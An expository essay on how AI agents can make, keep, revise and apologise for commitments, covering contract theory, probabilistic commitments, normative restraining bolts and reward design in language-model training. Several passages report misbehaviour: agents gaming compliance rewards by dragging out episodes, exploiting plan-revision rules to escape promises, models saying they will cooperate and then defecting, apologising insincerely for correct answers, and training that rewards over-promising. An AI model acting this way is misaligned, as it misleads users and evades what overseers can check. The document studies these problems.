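Without memory, the principal must make the same offer to every agent in a given state, however the agent got there. A generous offer persuades some agents to take a costly step to reach the state, but wastes money on agents that would have arrived anyway. In the hardness proof, choosing where to be generous amounts to finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, a problem known to be hard. A principal that keeps track of promised values can be generous only to the agents that took the costly step. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that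 finds a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time.

The algorithm rounds promised values to a grid, so promises can be slightly inaccurate, and the errors add up. If each step is accurate to within 0.01, a promise with 20 steps left can be off by as much as 0.2. A final correction mixes a small share of the principal's own reward into each payment. This restores the agent's incentives exactly but slightly lowers the principal's payoff.

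This depends on the principal sticking to its policy. If the agent skips the first job, the principal could still earn 2 − 3/4 = 5/4 by making the usual offer for the second. Withholding that offer would hurt the principal, so without a binding commitment the agent would have no reason to believe the threat. Bollini and colleagues note that other researchers studying this setting require the principal's contract to be optimal in every state. That requirement rules out such threats, and policies that depend only on the state are then sufficient.

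### Reputation as other people's memory

In what game theorists call a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, nobody can bind themselves. Each party's strategy depends only on facts that still affect payoffs, and is the best response to the other strategies from every state. A promise alone changes nobody's payoffs, so nobody acts on it.

A supplier's goods cost 3 to make and are worth 8 to a buyer, who promises to pay 5 after delivery. The situation repeats every week, and whether the buyer paid last week has no effect on what the goods cost or are worth. Like the stranger in the desert, the supplier foresees that the buyer will not pay, so it delivers nothing. Each week, the buyer misses out on a gain of 3 and the supplier on a gain of 2.

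Governments face a similar problem with inflation. QuantEcon's *Sustainable Plans for a Calvo Model* describes a government that decides once and for all, at the start, how fast the money supply will grow. The economist Guillermo Calvo showed in 1978 that governments choosing at other times would choose a different plan. Expectations of later money growth affect current prices, so promising restraint brings an early benefit. By the time the government has to act on the promise, that benefit is in the past. Each policymaker would like to be free of earlier promises but still bind its successors.

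Reputation can make the promise matter again. Suppose all suppliers refuse to deal with a buyer they know has failed to pay. At a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the buyer's future trade is worth 3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 27, far more than the 5 saved by not paying. If suppliers find out about a breach with probability $q$, the buyer does better to pay when

$$27\,q > 5,$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 0.19.

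The buyer's reward still doesn't include a term for the promise. But because the suppliers remember whether the buyer paid, future trade depends on payment, and a buyer that maximises an ordinary return can learn to pay. The drill example excluded this case by assuming that a loan and a gift lead to the same future.

But the suppliers also need a reason to consult the record. If the other suppliers ignore it and the buyer expects them to, the record may not help a supplier predict whether the buyer will pay this time, and the equilibrium without trade remains. The record is more useful if some buyers are reliable and others are not, because past payments are then evidence about future ones. That evidence affects the suppliers' expected payoffs, so they can use it even in a Markov perfect equilibrium.

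Reputation protects a promise only if other people can detect a breach and trace it to the debtor. A debtor who tried to keep a promise and failed can also lose reputation, because a supplier who sees the failure may not know about the effort.

### Promising a probability of success

In *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider agents that need no incentive to cooperate but can't be sure their actions will work. Their example is a surgeon who wants what the patient wants, but the procedure may fail or the surgeon may discover a more urgent problem during the operation. They argue that in an uncertain world an agent can commit only to what it will attempt.

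In their definition, a probabilistic commitment names a set of desired states $\Phi$, a time $T$ and a probability $\rho$. From the starting state $s_0$, the debtor must follow a policy $\pi$ for which

$$\Pr(s_T \in \Phi \mid \pi, s_0) \ge \rho.$$

Zhang and colleagues distinguish this *prescriptive* reading from a *predictive* one, in which $\rho$ is only the probability of success under the debtor's current plan. A debtor who announces 80% as a prediction can change the plan and announce 30% the next day. Under the prescriptive reading, the debtor may switch only to policies that meet the promised probability. Owens draws a similar distinction between predicting that one will come to a demonstration and promising to come.

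For example, a courier can take route A, which succeeds 90% of the time and costs 5, or route B, which succeeds 60% of the time and costs 1. The courier has promised an 80% chance of delivery. If it takes route A with probability $x$, it needs

$$0.9\,x + 0.6\,(1-x) \ge 0.8,$$

so $x$ must be at least 2/3. The cheapest way to keep the promise is to take A two thirds of the time, at an average cost of 5 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 ≈ 3.67. A courier that always takes the same route has to choose A and pay 5.

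*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, 2016) proves in general that a debtor may do strictly better by randomising. Randomising has no such advantage when the goal is to maximise expected reward, because the expected return from tossing a coin between two routes is an average of the routes' returns and can't exceed the better of the two. So no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can make the two-thirds mixture strictly best. The courier is minimising cost subject to a required level of success, which is the kind of goal that Bowling and colleagues found can violate the axioms of expected utility.

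A penalty for failure would not get the same result, because no penalty makes the courier prefer a mixture of routes. With a penalty of $F$, route A costs $5 + 0.1F$ on average and route B costs $1 + 0.4F$. The courier always takes B if $F$ is below 13.33 and always takes A if it is above. At exactly 13.33 it is indifferent between all mixtures, like the agent with a bonus of exactly 2 for returning the drill.

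### When the debtor's goals change

The penalty and the probabilistic commitment differ most when the courier's goals change. With a penalty of 20, route A costs 7 on average and B costs 9, so the courier takes A. If it then learns that A goes through a district it badly wants to avoid, which raises that route's cost before any penalty from 5 to 12, A costs 14 on average and B still costs 9. The courier switches to B, and the chance of delivery falls from 90% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues (2020) similarly object that when a contract lets a debtor withdraw by paying a penalty, the creditor knows it will be compensated if the debtor withdraws, but not how likely that is. A courier bound by a probabilistic commitment must still take A two thirds of the time, even though this now costs it 12 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 ≈ 8.33 on average.

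The rule is demanding, but Zhang and colleagues ask whether an agent has committed at all if it can drop a commitment whenever its preferred goal changes. The rule still leaves the debtor considerable freedom. If the courier comes to prefer route A for its own reasons, it can take A every time and give the creditor a 90% chance of success. If a new route C opens with an 80% chance of success at a cost of 2, the courier can use C instead of the mixture.

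However, the courier cannot first toss the coin and then switch to C only when the coin comes up A. That would give a chance of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 ≈ 73%, which is below the promised 80% that C alone offers. When the courier revises its plan, it also has to count what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

Being free to revise a plan while keeping a commitment can be valuable. In one of the 2016 experiments, a simulated Mars rover promised to leave a region on a set schedule and learned more about its rewards as it explored. Rovers that revised their plans within the commitment collected about two to three times as much reward as rovers that stuck to their first plan. In another experiment, a robot promised a user some chance of opening a gate. With an algorithm that planned in advance for everything the robot might learn about its rewards, the best promise for the robot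 and the user together was a 62% chance, compared with 50% for two simpler algorithms. Planning for a change of goals can thus make a stronger promise worthwhile, but the computation quickly becomes unmanageable as the problem grows.

A rule for revising plans can easily let the debtor escape its commitment. Suppose a courier promises a 50% chance of delivery and may switch to any plan that, judged from the evening before, also gives a 50% chance. Dry and wet mornings are equally likely, and the courier plans to deliver only if the morning is dry. On a dry morning, it switches to a plan to deliver only if the morning is wet, which the rule allows. On a wet morning, it keeps the original plan. It therefore never delivers, although every plan it adopts satisfies the rule.

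Zhang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their earlier method for revising plans could violate commitments in subtle ways. Under their corrected method, a new plan must be at least as likely to succeed from the present situation as the old plan was. On a dry morning the old plan made delivery certain, so the new one must as well.

The courier may also be unsure how good the routes are. Suppose A succeeds either always or only 80% of the time, with equal probability. Taking A two thirds of the time gives an 80% chance of delivery on average, which satisfies the 2020 definition, but the chance is only 73% if A succeeds 80% of the time. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) requires the promised probability to hold in every environment the agent might be in, so this courier would have to take A every time.

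Both definitions depend on what the debtor believes about the world. A courier that believes A succeeds 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, will take A two thirds of the time and conclude that it is keeping its promise, but the creditor's chance of success will be about 67%.

### Whether bad luck is a breach

Zhang and colleagues judge whether a debtor kept its promise by its policy, which is within its control. A courier that follows the two-thirds plan fails to deliver one time in five, but such a failure is not a breach, because the courier did everything it promised to do. A courier that always takes B breaks its promise even on the days when the parcel arrives.

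Zhang, Singh and Durfee give an example in which an agent promises an 80% chance of success but may, through bad luck, land in a state from which no plan offers that much. A rule that required 80% from every state would count this as a breach, so they measure the probability from the starting state.

This standard is fair to the debtor but hard for the creditor to apply. The creditor sees whether the parcel arrived, but usually not the policy. A courier that always takes B fails 40% of the time and an honest one fails half as often, so a single failure is only weak evidence of a breach. Over 50 independent deliveries, a creditor that treats 15 or more failures as evidence of a breach will wrongly accuse an honest courier about 6% of the time and miss one that always takes B about 5% of the time. A user can't run this test on an assistant that promises something only once.

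Some promises are also harder for the creditor to plan around than others. *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) compares promises to bring something about with promises to keep it as it is. Suppose someone promises an 80% chance that a closed door will be open by noon. The creditor can safely plan as if the door will not open before noon, because an earlier opening can only help. The paper proves a limit on how much the creditor can lose by planning this way.

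No such limit exists for a promise that an open door has an 80% chance of staying open until noon. Suppose a creditor assumes, as a precaution, that if the door closes at all, it will close immediately. If it is still open a minute later, the creditor will conclude that it is safe to walk there, and the door may close just as they arrive. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, suggest that the debtor should give more detail about such promises, such as when the door is likely to close, though this leaves the debtor less freedom to change its plans.

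Most promises don't state a probability. When someone says "you'll have the figures by Friday", the listener can fairly take that as close to a guarantee. A speaker who privately planned for an 80% chance of delivering can't dismiss a failure as bad luck. Even when the failure really is bad luck, the listener may be relying on the result. Some of the formal schemes that Zhang and colleagues review therefore require that when an agent finds it won't keep a commitment, it tells those who depend on it.

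## Apology and repair after a broken commitment

An agent that expects to miss a commitment can warn the people who depend on it, but once the deadline has passed, it can only apologise and try to put things right. Suppose the assistant in the grant example never checks the figures. The user submits the application and then finds that the travel costs in the text are 2,000 euros higher than in the budget.

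### The parts of an apology

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologies by people and machines, list twelve components. Nine of them usually appear in the wording, including the word "sorry", an explanation and a request for forgiveness. The other three lie in how the apologiser behaves. Four of the nine matter most for commitments (Harland and colleagues call the first "affirmation"):

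| Part | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "The travel costs are wrong because I didn't check the figures." |
| Responsibility | "I had agreed to check them, so this is my mistake." |
| Repair | "I'll check every figure now and draft a correction for the funder." |
| Reform | "From now on I'll check the text whenever you change the budget." |

Both the reason for an apology and the obligation it creates depend on past events. The assistant apologises because it agreed in turn 2 to check the text and broke that commitment. Its apology includes a promise to reform, which obliges it to check the text the next time the user changes the budget. This is a new commitment, and it can apply many times because the user can change the budget repeatedly.

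Harland and colleagues count keeping these new promises, which they call "demonstration", as one of the twelve components. In their example, a café server looking at a phone spills coffee on a customer's book, apologises, then replaces the book and puts the phone away. On this view, nobody can tell from the words alone whether an apology is complete.

A reward that ignores the past gives "I'm sorry I didn't check the figures" the same score whether or not the assistant had agreed to check them. If the assistant later skips another check, that also gets the same score whether or not the assistant had promised to do better.

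### Whether a chatbot's apology can be more than rote

In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold. The philosopher Nick Smith describes the opposite extreme, a categorical apology, which has twelve typical features, such as accepting blame, committing to reform and feeling sorrow. Smith treats these features as an ideal for measuring real apologies, so a chatbot that falls short of them might still be apologising. Magnus and colleagues therefore give two more arguments.

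An apology is an act performed with words, like an umpire's call, and Magnus and colleagues hold that it requires attitudes about oneself. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person sentences, but repeating those sentences doesn't produce first-person beliefs. Similarly, a person who hears someone say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that they are angry themselves.

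The other argument is moral. Accepting an apology means treating the other party as accountable and able to commit to change. Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and that even if they did, they could not make plans or sustain a long relationship. Many chatbots lose a conversation once the user closes it. If a chatbot performs better after apologising, that doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to improve.

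Users could still pretend that the apology is real, as they arguably do with a chatbot's statements. Magnus and colleagues reply that pretending a chatbot apologises only adds imaginary facts about the chatbot. Pretending that it makes statements, by contrast, is useful because they can inform the user about the world.

The best reply to them builds on their concession that a chatbot's apologies would carry information if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. They also accept that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. A user with wrong figures in a grant application mostly needs an apology to include an accurate acknowledgement, so they know what to fix, and a reliable promise of reform, so they know whether to trust the assistant with the next check. An airline feels no sorrow either when it turns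 a passenger away from an overbooked flight, but its apology is worth something if it comes with a seat on the next flight.

This reply leaves out remorse, which someone who feels wronged may want. But it shows that an apology without feeling can still be connected to conduct, and experiments can measure that connection.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (September 2026) had 14 models answer 210 questions, then challenged the answers with prepared objections, which produced 32,340 replies. About a third of the replies contained an apology. Of these, 58.7% kept the disputed claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology, so an apology was only a weak sign that the model had changed its position. A language model labelled the replies. On a sample, it agreed with a human annotator 97% of the time about apologies but only 71% of the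 time about what happened to the claim.

The model was often right to keep its claim, because about 96% of its first answers to factual questions were correct and the researchers objected regardless. It was wrong to apologise for those correct answers. Apologies also became more common as the objections became harsher, rising from 22.5% after mild objections to 42.4% after strong ones, although the underlying criticism was the same. This supports a complaint by Magnus and colleagues that chatbots apologise because a user is displeased, whether or not the chatbot has done anything wrong.

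### Amends as a contrary-to-duty obligation

Logicians use the term *contrary-to-duty obligation* for a duty that comes into force because someone has violated another duty. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. A driver must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. A promise creates a similar pair of duties:

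$$O(\text{keep}), \qquad O(\text{make amends} \mid \text{broken}).$$

Here $O(A)$ means that $A$ is obligatory, and $O(A \mid B)$ means that $A$ is obligatory if $B$ is the case.

The duty to make amends applies only after an agent breaks a promise, but a designer cannot replace it with a rule that forbids every course of events containing a breach. After the first breach, every possible continuation belongs to a forbidden course of events, so the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer making amends to doing nothing.

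A reward machine, the automaton that tracks what an agent owes, can represent the duty to make amends with one more state. In the drill example, the machine returned to "free" after a breach. It could instead move to "amends due" and stay there until the agent apologises and repairs the damage, or until the deadline passes and the agent receives a second penalty.

The sizes of these penalties determine what the agent learns. Suppose keeping a promise lowers the agent's reward by 4, while apologising, including any repair, lowers it by 1. Let $p$ be the penalty for breaking the promise and $q$ the penalty for failing to apologise afterwards.

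| What the agent does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | $4$ |
| Breaks it and apologises | $p + 1$ |
| Breaks it and stays silent | $p + q$ |

If $q$ is 2 and $p$ is 0, the agent breaks every such promise and apologises every time, because apologising loses it only 1 unit of reward, less than keeping the promise would. The agent keeps its promises only if $p + 1$ is greater than 4, so a further penalty above 3 has to remain after the apology. If the apology cancels that penalty, the agent again loses only 1 by breaking a promise. A user may well forgive the assistant, but if training removes the penalty when the user forgives, the agent learns to rely on being forgiven.

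Removing the duty to apologise doesn't help. With $q$ at 0, the agent never apologises, and $p$ must exceed 4 to make it keep its promises.

Rewarding good apologies raises the penalty needed to deter broken promises. If users like a graceful apology so much that it adds 2 to the agent's reward, the penalty $p$ and the apology together reduce that reward by only $p - 1$, so $p$ must exceed 5. Undetected breaches also raise the required penalty. If users notice half of all breaches, and the agent is penalised and apologises only when they do, the average reduction per breach is $0.5(p+1)$, so $p$ must exceed 7.

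### Restraining bolts

A method for training agents to follow such pairs of duties builds on the *restraining bolt*, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after a device that makes Star Wars droids obey. The restraining bolt gives the agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a formula in temporal logic.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) found that rewarding compliance can backfire when duties are conditional. An agent complies with "if you have made a promise, keep it" at every step where it has promised nothing, so it can collect more reward by prolonging the episode. In the paper's example, a merchant earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for delivering it to market, plus a reward $r$ for each step in which it has not broken a ban on taking wood. With a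 discount factor of 0.9, the merchant prefers obeying the ban to ignoring it only if $r$ is above 103.1, and prefers going to market to loitering among bandits only if $r$ is below 60.0, so no value of $r$ achieves both. An assistant that earned a bonus for every turn without a broken promise would likewise gain from dragging out the conversation.

*Normative restraining bolts* therefore penalise violations and pay nothing for compliance. For a duty to do $\alpha$ before a deadline $\delta$ once a condition $\beta$ holds, the formula for a violation is

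$$\Diamond\bigl(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha \;\mathsf{U}\; \delta)\bigr).$$

It is true if at some point $\beta$ holds and $\alpha$ then fails to happen before $\delta$. For the original promise, $\beta$ is "the budget is final" and $\alpha$ is the check. For the duty to make amends, $\beta$ is the breach and $\alpha$ is the apology and repair. A separate automaton watches for violations of each duty, and the agent's reward becomes

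$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_i r_i V_i(s,a),$$

where $r_i$ is the penalty for duty $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 at the moment of a violation and 0 otherwise. The state includes the states of all the automata, so this reward is Markov. After a violation the automaton resets, and the agent pays again for the next one.

With separate penalties for the breach and for the missing apology, this approach gives the penalties in the table above, and $p$ can still be set too low. In the 2024 version, designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced an ordered version that treats each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. In the example, it would have to set $p$ above 3.

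Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the norms never conflict, one policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, a promise broken seven steps from now counts for 0.48 of one broken today, so the agent would rather break two promises then than one now. The guarantee also covers only agents that have learned an optimal policy.

When norms conflict, the agent follows the higher-ranked one. AIhub describes a test in which the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It crossed one dangerous area because it could not reach the market otherwise. Later it could have gathered more resources by breaking the lower-ranked rule again, but it took the safe path, so the unavoidable breach did not lead it to treat the rule as void.

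Designers can also switch a norm off without retraining by setting its penalty to zero, but this would suspend the duty to keep all promises of that kind. To release an agent from a single promise, they have to make the release an event that the automaton recognises.

These experiments used small grid worlds. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since combined normative restraining bolts with deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation, which developers also use to train language models.

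A designer can avoid having to choose the size of the penalty for a breach. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) trained a Pac-Man agent under norms that forbade eating ghosts, although doing so raised its score. One of the training methods ranked compliance above the score, and the agent learned to comply regardless of the size of the punishment. An agent that ranks promises first would keep the promise in the example however little reward it would lose by apologising. It would also keep the promise if doing so lost it 40 instead of 4, for instance because of an emergency. With $p$ at 3.5, an agent without this ranking keeps the promise in the ordinary case but breaks it and apologises in an emergency, which seems closer to what people expect.

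In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) instead place a requirement on the policy itself. For example, a drone carrying hazardous material must avoid a playground with a certain probability, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until it does. Like the probabilistic commitments of Zhang and colleagues, such a requirement permits some failures, but apologising doesn't allow the agent to fail more often.

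### Why cheap apologies do not sustain cooperation

When independent agents deal with each other, no designer sets the penalties, and how much an agent loses by breaking a commitment depends on when the other side forgives. Evolutionary game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the theorists' models, players meet repeatedly and sometimes defect by mistake, and strategies that earn more become more common.

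Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, found that apologies work in such a model only if they cost enough. For example, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. The partner forgives anyone who apologises at a cost of $c$. A cheat who defects and apologises in every round gets $5 - c$ each time, which is more than the 3 from honest cooperation if $c$ is below 2.

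A player who defected by accident has more reason to pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, restoring cooperation is worth (3 − 1) × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 if the alternative is permanent mutual defection. An apology cost between 2 and 18 therefore deters the cheat but not the honest player. In 2015, Luis Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues found a similar threshold for players who had agreed in advance to cooperate.

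Apologies can be safeguarded by being hard to fake as well as by being costly. In Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor's 2018 models, guilty apologies evolved more easily when guilt was hard to fake and when the cost of apologising was low or moderate. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, points out that evolutionary models explain behaviour, and that any psychological trait that causes the behaviour might be enough. On that reasoning, costly apologies could sustain cooperation between programs that feel nothing. But a language model can produce an apology at almost no cost, and nothing about the text makes it hard to fake.

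### An agent that changes its priorities when it apologises

A designer can make the promised reform part of apologising, instead of attaching a penalty to the apology. *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) does this with a simulated household robot that has to collect rubbish and return home. The robot should also avoid leaving the table out of place or running over the cat's tail, but the room's layout means it can't finish the job without doing at least one of them.

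The robot follows a cycle that Harland and colleagues call Act-Assess-Apologise. It acts, observes whether the user is upset, and checks whether something it just did could be the reason. If so, it apologises and changes its priorities before acting again.

During training, the robot gains 50 points for finishing the job and loses 1 for every step. It has separate scores for the table and the cat, and loses 50 points from the relevant score if it displaces the table or disturbs the cat. The robot learns how each action affects all three totals. When choosing an action, it tries to bring each total up to a threshold, in a fixed order, before improving any of them further. With a threshold of 0 for the cat, any disturbance counts as a failure. A threshold of −50 removes this constraint, because the cat total can't fall below −50.

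The learned values stop changing once training ends. If the user gets upset when the robot runs over the cat's tail, the robot apologises with a fixed template and raises the threshold for the cat to 0. This switches it to different behaviour that it has already learned, without any new reward, and it keeps the new threshold in later episodes. An agent built this way can't apologise and carry on as before unless it knows no better way to act.

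In one layout, when the user cared only about the cat, robots starting from six of the eight threshold settings went from always disturbing the cat to never disturbing it, but they then always left the table out of place. When the user cared about both the cat and the table, the robot disturbed the cat and apologised in all 800 episodes. When it apologises again for the same harm, the template makes it say that it cannot improve further. This is at least honest, since the robot could not have kept a promise to reform.

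The robot was less reliable at working out what it had done wrong. In the other layout, with a user who cared only about the cat, its apologies were accurate in only 8% to 29% of cases, excluding starting settings in which it never apologised. The simulated user got upset only about the robot's behaviour, which makes assigning blame much easier than it would be with a person.

### What language models do after apologising

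Nothing comparable ties a language model's apology to its next action. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) tested how closely the two correspond in four models: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two copies of the same model played a Prisoner's Dilemma scored in penalties. In the standard version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. Two other versions changed the penalty for mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

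The researchers told the models how the first round had ended, rather than having them play it, and used each of the four possible outcomes. Each player then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After the players had seen each other's decisions and messages, the researchers asked each for its next move in a separate prompt.

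The experiments repeated every condition ten times and produced 8,640 records of two players each. In 480 of them, the players knew only how the current round had ended. In 7,680, the researchers also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it. In the remaining 480, players could offer compensation with an apology.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised when they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. The difference was smaller for Claude and Mistral. When Mistral had no information about an earlier round, it apologised every time it had cooperated and the other player had defected, and both players then defected in all 30 trials.

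The next table shows how often each model cooperated after apologising in the trials without compensation. "Partner" is the other copy of the same model.

| Model | Cooperated after apologising for its own defection | Partner cooperated in those trials | Cooperated after apologising for mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% |
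| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% |

Claude cooperated less often when it did not apologise than when it did. Without an apology, it cooperated in 41% of trials after its own defection and 51% after mutual defection. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated more often without an apology (94% of trials) than with one (49%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently after defecting that their behaviour with and without an apology could not be compared.

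Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that these are associations, because the models chose when to apologise. After defecting, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but in 23% if only Claude had. Mutual apology in the earlier round may also have made Claude more willing to cooperate, in which case apologies and cooperation would go together even if neither affected the other.

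The models' stated reasons were not a reliable guide to their behavior either. When Claude chose "repair trust" after its own defection, both players cooperated in about 74% of trials. When Mistral chose the same reason, both cooperated in about 23% and both defected in about 49%. In one trial, Mistral proposed cooperating in the next round and then defected. Some mismatches may come from confusion, however. Claude sometimes recommended that both players choose "Option A" to cooperate, although Option A was defection. A model that then picks Option A has followed its own recommendation but mislabeled defection as cooperation.

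The first-round defections broke no promise, since the players had agreed on nothing beforehand. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about whether an agent acts on the reform it offers, which is the second way an apology depends on the past. It covers only one move after the apology, so it can't show whether reform lasts.

In the compensation experiment, a player who apologised could take over some of the other's penalty points. After its own defection, each model had 30 trials:

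| Model | Trials with compensation | Compensating player then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 36% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 60% | 3% |

Compensation did not reliably mark sincere apologies, since it was often not followed by cooperation. For Claude, both players cooperated in only 3 of the 14 trials with compensation, compared with 9 of the 16 without. Mistral gave compensation after every mutual defection, at an average of 2 points, and then defected again in 70% of those trials.

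Mistral behaves like the agent that breaks its promise and incurs the penalty of 1, but the experiment is a weak test of whether apologies that require a sacrifice work. The transferred points had no effect on any later score, and the experiment ended with the next move, so the language models did not face the lasting loss that deters cheats in the evolutionary models.

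## How language models are rewarded across a conversation

Both a language model and the program that scores its replies during training can usually read the whole transcript, including any earlier promise. But the scoring procedure may still ignore the promise, and the score for making a promise may not account for the drawbacks of keeping it.

### What the reward can see

Most assistants learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form, raters compare two replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same context $c$, and a reward model learns a score $r(c,y)$ that fits their choices. The usual assumption, which Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, set out before departing from it, is that

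$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid c) = \sigma\bigl(r(c,y) - r(c,y')\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. A reply that scores 1 higher wins about 73% of comparisons.

If $c$ is the whole conversation, this score can do what the designer of the drill reward wanted. It can rank "title plus checked figures" above "title only" when the assistant promised to check the figures, and below it when the assistant promised nothing.

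Whether the score does this depends on the raters. Suppose those who read the whole conversation prefer the reply with the check 90% of the time. Those who read only the last exchange prefer it 30% of the time, because the user asked for a title and got a page of figures as well. If a share $k$ of the raters read everything, the reply with the check wins most comparisons when

$$0.9\,k + 0.3\,(1-k) > 0.5,$$

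that is, when $k$ is above one third. If only a quarter of them do, the reward model learns to prefer the broken promise. Raters are most tempted to skim long conversations, which are also where old promises are easiest to miss.

Adding the same number to the scores of all replies to $c$ doesn't change the differences between them, so even careful raters' choices cannot determine that number. Comparisons in turn 20 can teach the reward model that keeping an open promise is better than breaking it, but not whether a conversation with that promise is better or worse than one without it. Raters who compare promising with declining in turn 2 would need to know this, but they have to guess.

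### Where the past drops out

Developers sometimes shorten what the model reads. Lang and colleagues define the state of an ordinary dialogue as the whole dialogue so far, but for an agent that uses software tools, the state is the original request plus a running summary of the results. A promise the agent makes while working stays in the state only if each new summary repeats it. If each summary has a 5% chance of dropping the promise, it has about a 40% chance of remaining after 18 summaries. If the promise is missing only from the model's copy, it can't affect the model's later actions, and if it is missing only from the scorer's copy, it can't affect the reward.

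Rewards for the final result can ignore the past even when the agent's full history is kept. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent's state contains the request and everything it has since thought, done and observed, but the reward is 1 or 0 and depends only on the request and the final answer. Suppose two agents given the same request promise to ask before spending money, and one does ask while the other spends without asking. If both reach the same answer, they earn the same reward.

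*Self-Credit* uses GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 0.5 above the average. In the basic method, every step of an attempt gets the attempt's score. So if a successful attempt contains a promise that the agent later broke, training makes both the promise and the breach more likely.

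Rewarding the result encourages the promised act if the act improves the result. Suppose unchecked grant applications contain an error 20% of the time, and any error reduces the reward from 1 to 0. Checking then adds 0.2 to the expected reward, so the assistant learns to check if the effort subtracts 0.1, but not if it subtracts 0.3. In both cases, it learns the same behavior whether or not it promised to check. This is the same as the drill problem, except that here the record of the promise is fully visible.

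Such rewards are common. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that many methods for training agents over several turns score the attempt as a whole, and that researchers still judge the agents largely by whether they complete the task. An agent that completes its tasks but breaks promises along the way would therefore score well in both training and evaluation.

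### How a turn-level reward produces over-promising

A return that stops at the end of the turn causes a different problem, which affects making promises more than keeping them. Suppose that in turn 2 a user asks the assistant to do a tedious job later. Agreeing scores 3 and declining scores 0, because people like to hear yes. Doing the job in turn 20 then scores −10. Agreeing and doing the job totals 3 − 10 = −7 over the whole conversation, so the assistant should decline. But a turn-level reward counts only the 3 points in turn 2, so it trains the assistant to agree.

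Whether a learner keeps the promise in turn 20 depends on the penalty for breaking it. The turn-level learner treats turn 20 as a new problem with the promise already in the transcript, and compares the loss of 10 from keeping the promise with the penalty. A learner trained on the undiscounted return of the whole conversation makes the same comparison in turn 20, but takes the result into account in turn 2.

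| Penalty for a breach | Turn-level reward | Total | Conversation-level return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | promises, then breaks it | 3 | promises, then breaks it | 3 |
| 5 | promises, then breaks it | −2 | declines | 0 |
| 12 | promises, then keeps it | −7 | declines | 0 |

If the reward ignores the promise, as in the first row, a longer return doesn't help and even makes the insincere promise the best plan for the whole conversation. With a penalty of 12, the turn-level learner keeps its word but still over-promises, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only broken promises.

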